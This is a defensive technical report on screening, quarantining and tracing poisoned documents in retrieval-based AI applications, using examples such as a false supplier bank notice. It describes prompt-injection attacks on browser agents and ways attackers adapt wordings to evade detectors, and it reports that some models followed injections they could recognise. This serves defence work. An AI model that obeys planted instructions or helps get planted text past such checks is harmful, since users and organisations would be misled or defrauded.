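Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of the recent tests, reported in *BrowseSafe++* (2026). They collected web pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026, kept the real injections word for word, and rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy. For each page with an injection, they made an otherwise identical copy without it. They tested 16 models and their own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on three text formats. The table gives results for web page code (HTML) and for Markdown, a simple text format that is closer to what many pipelines store. The detection rates are approximate and are calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, given equal numbers of attacked and clean pages.

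| Detector | False alarms, HTML | False alarms, Markdown | Attacks detected, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 7.4% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 15.1% | 97% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | 21.2% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 21.0% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 68.7% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 6.5% | 16% |

On Markdown, none of these comes close to the 1% false-alarm rate in the worked example. Claude Opus 5.5 would flag about 3,800 clean documents out of 100,000 and miss roughly a fifth of the attacks. Llama 3.1 8B has few false alarms on HTML because it hardly flags anything.

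These rates may be higher than an ordinary document store would see. The team started from pages that a detector or phrase search had marked as suspicious, so the clean copies probably contain more suspicious-looking text than an average company file. The comparison also favours BrowseSafe-Guard, because the team trained it on other pages from the same collection. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes AI search products.

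The team's method of assembling its collection gives rare evidence about false alarms outside a laboratory. The agent's detector had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the team added others that matched a list of suspicious phrases. Three language models then voted twice each on every page, and a page needed four of the six votes to count as an injection. Only 58,036 of the 1,092,957 distinct pages (5.3%) met that threshold. Even if the detector had flagged every confirmed injection, no more than about 11% of its alarms would have been correct. These figures are estimates because they depend on the language models' judgments.

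Chen, Zhang and colleagues also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one but followed it when given a user's task. This is a good reason to screen documents in a separate step, even if the model that writes the answers is good at detecting injections.

Makers of detectors often publish much lower false-alarm rates. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a reported accuracy of 98.49% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for PromptSentinel-X, tested on 465 records. It attributes such results to training and test examples that come from the same collection. The paper describes a competing detector, but its objection is sound. The test is also too small, since 0.5% of 465 records is about two. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to run it on about 3,000 clean documents without a single alarm. Many companies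 have enough documents to do this themselves.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing a detector on data from the same datasets it was trained on inflates its score. He combined 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text, and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they read each example. On new examples from the same datasets, a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B scored a random malicious text above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. The figure fell to 91.2% when he left out each dataset in turn during training and tested the classifier on the one left out.

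Part of the explanation is that the classifiers had learned to recognise the datasets. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious text and five only harmless text, so a classifier that recognised the style of, say, Enron emails could answer correctly without looking for an attack. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a simpler version of this problem. In an early version of its test, the attacks were single sentences of about 20 words and the harmless examples were documents of about 120 words. A classifier could score almost perfectly by measuring length, so the later version places the attack sentences in the middle of ordinary documents. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, but he published his code so that others can check the result.

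Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a detector is usable, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues. If 10 of the 100,000 documents in a store are malicious, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) focuses on harmless text about security, which detectors tend to block. It also cites earlier work arguing that a very low false-alarm rate is a primary requirement for detectors in real use, because attacks are so rare.

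A pipeline might send a human reviewer only the documents that a detector scores as borderline, but the reviewer would then never see an attack that the detector confidently rates as harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) therefore measures how confident detectors are when they miss an attack, which an accuracy figure doesn't show.

### Attackers who adapt

All of these tests use attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can try a new wording after each failure. Fomin cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues got past 12 defences against prompt injection and similar attacks by adapting to each one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a program that rewrote failed injections using feedback from the target. Injections that had worked on only a few percent of tasks succeeded up to 95.41% of the time after rewriting, and 78.79% on average across the targets. However, the program adapted its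 attacks to the AI agents that read the pages, not to the detectors, so these figures don't show how often BrowseSafe-Guard would miss a rewritten injection.

If an upload form displays "rejected: possible prompt injection", an attacker can change a sentence and try again until the file goes through. The form should show the same acknowledgement for every upload and limit the number of attempts. Neither measure helps much if the company uses a detector that anyone can download, because the attacker can test wordings privately and upload only the one that works.

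### Near-duplicates and sudden bursts

Scammers and propagandists often publish the same text many times with small changes, which a search for exact copies won't catch. To find near-duplicates, software can split each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the sets of runs, A and B:

similarity = (runs in both A and B) / (runs in A or B)

Two 300-word pages might be identical except for an airline's name, which appears ten times. Each page has 296 runs of five consecutive words, and each appearance of the name changes up to five of them, so the pages share at least 246. Their similarity is at least 246 / 346, or 0.71, while two separately written pages about refunds would share few runs. Replacing names and numbers with a placeholder before the comparison would raise the score to 1, and would have grouped any of Woodard's 154 fake airline pages that shared a template.

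Finding near-duplicates shows the operator how many independent sources a claim has. NSA, CISA and partners recommend trusting material from the web only when it appears on many different sites, because an attacker would have to poison all of them. But the fake support numbers did appear on many sites, so the rule is safe only if the operator first groups the copies and counts each group once. This still misses copies that a scammer has rewritten or translated. A near-duplicate also doesn't prove an attack, since invoices, contracts and successive versions of a policy are nearly identical too.

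The pipeline can also watch for sudden increases in uploads. If a supplier portal receives an average of four files a day at random times, it should receive 12 or more in a day by chance about once in three years, so 12 would be a reasonable alarm level. But real uploads bunch together at the end of a quarter or when a department moves its archive, so the operator would have to set the level from the portal's own history. Separate limits for each account and sender make a burst easier to see.

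Both checks work against campaigns that rely on volume, such as the dozens of PDFs that appeared at Michigan within a day. They can't detect a lone well-written document, and the experiments with one planted text per question show that one document can be enough for an attack to work.

### Checking facts against a record

The best way to catch a plain false statement is to compare it with a source the operator already trusts. Software can find the phone numbers, links, account numbers and prices in a document and look them up in a source such as the finance department's supplier list or the product catalogue. The document can proceed if the details match, but the pipeline should hold it if they conflict.

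Harlow's notice would fail this check because its account number differs from the one in the supplier list. An employee would then call Harlow on the phone number already on file, not the one in the notice. The check can't tell fraud from a genuine change of bank, which would also fail, but it ensures that somebody asks Harlow before the new account number is indexed.

A conflict with the record is also easier to review than a high classifier score. A reviewer who sees two account numbers side by side knows whom to call, but can't tell from a score of 0.93 why the classifier flagged the document.

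Checking documents against an existing record works only for facts that somebody has already recorded. If the supplier list has no entry for a new supplier, the pipeline can only mark the details as unconfirmed. The check works poorly for claims written as ordinary prose, such as that an airline has relaxed its refund rules, because software first has to interpret them. The record also must not be updated from the documents it is used to check. If a program copies bank details from incoming PDFs into the supplier list, a false notice will pass the check because its details will match the ones copied from it.

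Xu and colleagues list a related research system, RAGShield, that compares numerical claims across sources and over time. It works on passages after retrieval, but an operator could run a similar comparison before indexing. For example, checking against the accounts would flag a quarterly report with every figure halved, like the one Copilot produced in Måløy's test.

### The AWS design

AWS's published design shows how some of these checks fit together. It has two parts, which an operator can use separately.

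The part aimed at hidden text starts when someone uploads a file to a storage area, which triggers a small program that converts the file to PDF. Textract, Amazon's OCR service, renders each page as an image and reads the words. Another program saves them as plain text in a separate storage area, and the knowledge base indexes only that copy. White text is left out because it isn't visible in the image. AWS says Textract reads printed text in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, so a company with Japanese or Arabic documents would need different OCR software.

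The other part looks for suspicious content in plain text files, so it can run after the first part. A language-recognition service gives each document a confidence score for the language it detects. AWS suggests 85% as a possible threshold. A lower score may mean that the document contains encoded text that a filter couldn't read, so a language model tries to decode it. A small classifier then classifies the document, and anything suspicious goes to a separate storage area for human review.

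The language check will miss some encoded text, because one short encoded sentence in a 40-page English report would hardly lower the report's overall score. It might also flag a harmless parts list or bilingual contract for scoring below the threshold. Checking each chunk separately would make the encoded sentence easier to catch, but it would probably produce more false alarms on tables.

In the second part, the check starts after the file has arrived, and clean files stay where they are. If the knowledge base reads from the same storage area, it could index a file before the classifier has finished checking it. The operator can prevent this by letting the knowledge base read only from an area for approved files.

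AWS admits that the filters won't catch everything and that misleading information is hard to detect accurately. Neither part compares a document's facts with a record or looks for near-duplicates and bursts. Harlow's notice, in ordinary black type and plain English, would probably pass both. The undated post also says that no model has been trained to detect indirect prompt injection, but BrowseSafe-Guard now has been.

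### What official guidance asks for

NSA, CISA and partners give the most detailed advice on admitting data. They advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible, verify data before taking it in, and digitally sign it at that point so that later changes can be detected. They also call for a log of where data came from and how it has changed, which people can add to but not alter. To guard against false content, they recommend fact-checking and comparing sources. They also advise removing near-duplicates, though the reason they give is that unintended copies can make a trained model less accurate. Most of this advice concerns training data, and the agencies don't say how suspicious a document must be before an operator should hold it. They say the field is changing too quickly to prescribe precise filtering methods for developers of large models.

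In its 2025 entry on embeddings, OWASP recommends validating every document before it enters a knowledge base, auditing regularly for hidden code and poisoning, and keeping tamper-proof logs of what the application retrieves. It also recommends accepting data only from trusted and verified sources. A company can follow that last recommendation for its product manuals but not for CVs, support tickets or enquiries from new customers, which come from strangers.

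OWASP published a new edition of its risk list in August 2026 and says the ranking draws on thousands of real incidents as well as experts' opinions (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection is still first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Data and model poisoning is now fifth and weaknesses in embeddings ninth, each one place lower than in 2025. An email that injects instructions into Copilot is both a poisoned document and a prompt injection, so the lower rankings don't necessarily mean that poisoned documents matter less.

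The new edition also links the risks it lists to publications by NIST, the US standards institute, and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. NIST's main publication on these attacks, NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on machine learning and possible countermeasures. A security team can use NIST AI 100-2 and ATLAS to check that its plans cover the known kinds of attack and to describe incidents in the same terms as other organisations. Because both are reference works, the team would still have to choose its own checks, their order and their thresholds.

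If an organisation lacks the resources to check web-crawled data properly, the agencies recommend not using it until someone builds a trustworthy way to vouch for web content. Their advice is about datasets, but a small company that plans to index thousands of outside web pages for its assistant faces the same choice. It may be better off indexing a few dozen pages that an employee has read.

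## Quarantine, tracing and removal

Quarantine means holding a document where the application can't retrieve it until a reviewer releases or rejects it. For example, when Harlow's bank notice fails the check against the supplier list, it is quarantined until an employee can call Harlow. Other documents pass every check and turn out to be false weeks later, so the operator also needs a way to find and remove everything that came from them.

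### The states of a document

| State | What the application can do with the document | Who can change the state |
|---|---|---|
| Received | Nothing yet | The pipeline, when its checks finish |
| Held | Nothing | A reviewer who didn't submit the document |
| Restricted | Retrieve it for certain users or questions, with limits on what else it does in the same request | A reviewer, or the pipeline if a later check fails |
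| Released | Retrieve it for any user with permission to read it | A reviewer, or the pipeline if a later check fails |
| Rejected | Nothing, and the pipeline refuses new copies | A senior reviewer, if the submitter appeals |

The pipeline can hold a document automatically, but only a person can release one that has failed a check. That person should know the subject. Someone in finance can find out whether Harlow has changed banks, while a security analyst may only be able to say that the file contains no malware. Submitters shouldn't release their own files, because an attacker with a stolen account could then do the same. The pipeline also shouldn't release a file just because nobody has reviewed it in time, since an attacker could then flood the queue and wait.

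A held file can still do harm if other software reads it. Many document systems create a preview and a summary as soon as a file arrives. If a language model writes the summary, it has already read any instructions in the file, and the summary may carry the false account number into the index as a new document that is not on hold. In one of the ReLeak attacks on Copilot, data leaked while Microsoft's servers processed new files in the background, before anyone had opened them. The pipeline should therefore start these jobs only after a file is released. If it later holds a released document, it should also clear the previews and saved answers that came from that document. Reviewers need a plain viewer for held files rather than an assistant with access to the company's records.

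### Delay and freshness

Holding a document for longer helps only if somebody learns something about it in the meantime. The PDFs that ZeroFox found on the University of Michigan's shared drive were less than a day old. An index that held new files from the drive for 24 hours, then checked whether they were still there, would have excluded any that the university had deleted by then, but it would still have added any that the university hadn't noticed.

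A news index loses much of its value if articles are held for a day. The operator can immediately release articles from vetted publishers and hold those from unknown sites until a second, independent source reports the same thing. This puts small local papers at a disadvantage when they have a story first. It also leaves few pages in the index on a breaking story, so a false article from a vetted publisher would have little competition. The application could tell the reader when an answer rests on a single report.

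Support desks have even less time, since a customer may be waiting for an answer about the file they just sent. But the file usually matters only to that customer's case, so the desk can release it for that case within seconds and keep it out of the knowledge base used to answer other customers. If the case warrants a help article, an employee can write one for a reviewer to approve.

A recruitment system can usually delay ranking applicants until the company has reviewed every flagged CV. If applications stay open for two weeks, there is time to do this. But if a held CV reaches the recruiter after the interviews are full, the applicant has in effect been rejected over hidden text that may have come from a template. The ranking should start only once the review is finished, or a recruiter should read the remaining CVs without the software.

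### Trust labels and separate indexes

A restricted document needs a label that the application can check at every step. Each chunk of the document has to carry a copy of the label, which should record where the chunk came from, how far the operator trusts that source, and who may read the chunk.

The application also needs a rule for text that draws on several chunks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the usual one. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and its permitted readers are

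readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

where x and y are the two inputs and ∩ keeps only the people on both lists. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read Harlow's email, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read the internal note on prices. Only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. The summary is also untrusted, because Harlow's email is. *SPA* (2026), a design for assistants that keep information between requests, applies the same rule to summaries so that an attacker can't "launder" an untrusted email by having a model rewrite it.

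Separate indexes add protection that labels alone don't give. In the example of Harlow's account number, the planted notice pushed the finance rule out of the two chunks the model received. If the application instead takes two chunks from an index of the company's own records and one from an index of outside documents, the planted notice can fill only the outside place, and the model still receives the rule to telephone the supplier. A company that serves several customers can likewise give each customer a separate index, so that one customer's upload can't appear in another's answers. However, the company then has more indexes to maintain, and the application may miss a good answer if it searches the wrong one.

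Labels protect data only if the program around the model enforces them, because the model may not act on a note in the prompt that a chunk is untrusted. The program can refuse to retrieve private records for a request that already contains an untrusted chunk, remove links and images that point outside the company, and block actions such as sending email or changing a payment. These protections should work regardless of the order in which the assistant reads things. If it reads the price note first and Harlow's email second, the program must block outgoing messages from then on. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) recommends marking sensitive data when the application reads it and blocking any call that would send it to an unauthorised destination.

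### What the limits prevent and what they cost

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested limits of this kind at Microsoft with an agent called FIDES. FIDES replaces untrusted text with a placeholder that the main model can pass on unread, for example when forwarding an email. If the task requires reading the text, a second model with no access to tools reads it and puts its answer in another placeholder. The main model can open a placeholder, but it then loses permission to take important actions.

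The team used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a simple agent running on GPT-4o. With checks, the team's manual review found no successful attacks against either the simple agent or FIDES. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted a few successes, which the team discounted because the program had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only altered some text.

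That last exclusion matters for false content. An assistant that repeats Harlow's false account number in a summary has only altered text, so the zero doesn't cover it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* notes that planted content can sway a model's judgement without containing any instruction. The limits stop the assistant from paying the false account by itself, but an employee who trusts the summary can still pay it.

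The limits also prevented many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Simple agent, no checks | Simple agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks fail by design. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill, and the program can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. The travel tasks mostly used tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so the policy didn't reduce the simple agent's performance there. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model, it completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models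 would probably handle placeholders even better, but they still couldn't complete tasks that the policy forbids.

Kolluri and colleagues, who include several members of the FIDES team, argue that such comparisons exaggerate the drawbacks. Many real products require a person to approve every important action, while the undefended agents in these tests act without approval. With labels, a person needs to approve only actions that would break the policy. On AgentDojo, even simple label checks reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5, with no loss in completed tasks. An agent that took the policies into account when planning needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

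An agent can ask the user to vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email instead of each action. This saves time, but it gives the user a reviewer's power to release a document from quarantine. If the email contains hidden text, the user may approve instructions they can't see, so the application should show them the extracted text the model will read as well as the email as it appears on screen.

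One drawback of labels is that they can spread too far. An assistant that reads an untrusted newsletter and then books a meeting from the user's own calendar may treat the booking as untrusted, even though the newsletter didn't affect it. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and reduces it by estimating which inputs influenced an action. Under a policy like that of FIDES, its method let through none of 34 attacks in AgentDojo. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a method that let through 8% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of stopping all 34.

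### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If the false notice reached the index without a label, an employee might ask for Harlow's account number, receive the false one, and learn from Harlow that it is wrong. The operator should quarantine the documents used to generate the answer and warn the finance department before looking for the exact cause, because other employees may be about to pay the same account.

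The application's log should contain the question, the answer and an identifier for each chunk the model received. Without the log, an investigator would have to ask the question again, and the index or the model may have changed since. In this example, the log lists two chunks, and a person can read both. An application that retrieves 50 chunks needs a tool to narrow them down.

The same research group built both of the tracing tools in Xu and colleagues' survey. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a user's complaint about an answer. It retrieves the top k chunks for the question and asks a language model whether each one would lead to that answer. It sets aside the chunks that would and searches again until it has found k harmless ones. It repeats the search because removing one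 planted chunk can move another into the top k.

In tests with three attacks and three collections, RAGForensics classified 97.4–99.6% of the chunks correctly. It can also help rule out poisoning. If the application still gives the wrong answer after the suspected chunks are removed, the error probably came from the model. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that cause random wrong answers, because no single false statement connects the answers to the planted text.

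RAGForensics also fails against some attacks that make an application refuse to answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that it missed 79% of the texts planted by one such attack, Phantom, in one collection and 87% in another. The instructions in those texts misled the model checking them. Four attacks of this type still succeeded 55–97% of the time after the team removed everything RAGForensics had flagged.

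The group's newer tool, RAGOrigin, ranks the chunks by similarity to the question, divides them into groups of k, and has the model answer from one group at a time. It stops when at least half the groups tested so far don't produce the wrong answer. If k is five and only the first group produces it, the tool stops after two groups, or ten chunks. Instead of asking a model for a verdict on each chunk, it scores each one on how closely it matches the question and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It then clusters the chunks by score and flags the higher-scoring cluster.

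RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones it examined. After the researchers removed the flagged texts, no attack worked more than 1% of the time. However, the tool always divides texts into two clusters by score, so it can flag some even when none of them caused the model's mistake.

Both tools look for the text that produced a reported answer, even if that answer is correct. If an attacker reports Harlow's correct account number as wrong, the tools may flag the genuine supplier record. The RAGOrigin study mainly assumes that users report errors honestly. An operator should therefore quarantine flagged chunks rather than delete them until someone has checked the disputed fact.

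### Tracing through token influence

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a method called TRACE that doesn't need a complaint. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document affects the model's tendency to write "Yes, the answer is:". The influence of token i is

influence(i) = ‖∇ᵢ log P(y | x)‖

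where x is the document, y is that phrase, and ∇ᵢ shows how the probability responds to small changes in the token's embedding. TRACE picks out the most influential words in each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase stands out in several documents, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase in place of y. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur across documents.

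At a balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of the attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean questions. At a stricter setting, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.7%. At the most sensitive setting, it identified at least part of the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on two of the collections and more than 70% on HotpotQA. This could help an investigator who knows that something is wrong but not which statement is false.

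TRACE can raise false alarms when honest documents agree, because it works by detecting agreement between documents. Chen and colleagues collected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate on these rose to 39%. Several old invoices with Harlow's real account number could set off the alarm in the same way. A lone false notice might not set it off, because TRACE wasn't tested on attacks that use a single document. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, and companies that rent a closed model usually don't have that access.

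Because of its false alarms, TRACE is more useful for investigating complaints than for screening every question. If 10 of 10,000 questions retrieve planted documents, the balanced setting would catch about 9 of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. If an operator runs it only on 100 complaints, 20 of them caused by poisoning, it would catch about 18 and raise about 11 false alarms.

### Copies, summaries and earlier answers

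Once the operator has identified the bad chunk, its provenance shows which PDF it came from and who supplied it. The operator then investigates further, starting from the PDF.

| What may contain the false account number | Record that helps to find it |
|---|---|
| Other chunks of the PDF | Document identifier on each chunk |
| Copies and slightly altered versions | File fingerprints and near-duplicate search |
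| Other files from the same sender | Upload log |
| Summaries and reports | List of the sources for each one |
| Saved memories | Provenance of each entry |
| Answers already given | Log of questions, answers and retrieved chunks |

Summaries are easy to overlook because they may carry an employee's name and have no visible link to Harlow. They can also pass an error on to later reports, as in Håkon Måløy's test of Copilot in Word. The investigator has to trace the sources through every generation of reports, which is possible only if the application recorded each report's sources when it wrote the report.

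The log may show that the false notice was among the retrieved chunks for 60 answers. Many of those answers may have been about delivery times and not included the account number, so the operator can search them for the number and contact the people who received it. Correcting the index won't alert an employee who has already copied the number into a payment form. Companies often delete logs because they contain employees' questions, which may be sensitive. If the company keeps logs for only 30 days and false answers were given over three months, it can't identify everyone who received one.

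### Rollback, deletion and rescanning

A versioned snapshot is a copy of the index from a known date. If the PDF arrived on 3 March and the operator discovered the problem on 24 March, restoring the 2 March snapshot would remove the PDF and every chunk made from it. It would also remove every legitimate document added since. Deleting the PDF's chunks by their identifier is more precise when the operator knows what to remove. A rollback makes more sense when an attacker had write access for three weeks and nobody can tell which files they changed. The operator can then screen the newer documents and add them back.

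Deleting a document from a vector index means removing every chunk's text and embedding. Some indexes first mark an entry as deleted and erase it later, and copies of the index on other servers may take time to update. The operator should test the removal by asking the original question again and searching for the false account number.

The PDF may also return. If it is still in the shared folder, the next scheduled update will index it again. Restoring a snapshot made after 3 March would also bring it back. The operator should keep a list of rejected files and check new uploads and restored snapshots against it, using a near-duplicate search to find edited versions.

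When a detector improves, the operator can run it on documents that passed the old version. The pipeline needs the original files to look for hidden text again. A rescan of a million files with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers can start with the flagged documents that the application retrieves most often, and the pipeline can restrict the others until someone has read them.

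### Live web results and trained models

An operator whose application searches the live web can block a poisoned page's address or its whole site within that application, but must ask the site's owner to delete the page or the search engine to delist it. Blocking a university's entire domain because of one PDF would also exclude its genuine pages, while blocking only the PDF's address would miss copies elsewhere. The operator should save the text of each page the application uses, because the page may have changed or disappeared by the time someone complains.

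When a model has learned poisoned content in training, there isn't even a retrieval log to link an answer to a document. Deleting a page from the training data protects future models trained on that data, but the existing model keeps whatever it learned. Changing that requires retraining the model or training it further. The poisoned pages are also hard to find, since the gibberish trigger needed only 250 documents.

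A company that rents the model can do neither. It can supply the correct fact with the question, though the model may not always use that fact. It can also compare account numbers in the finished answer with the supplier list before an employee sees them. This check works regardless of where the false number came from.
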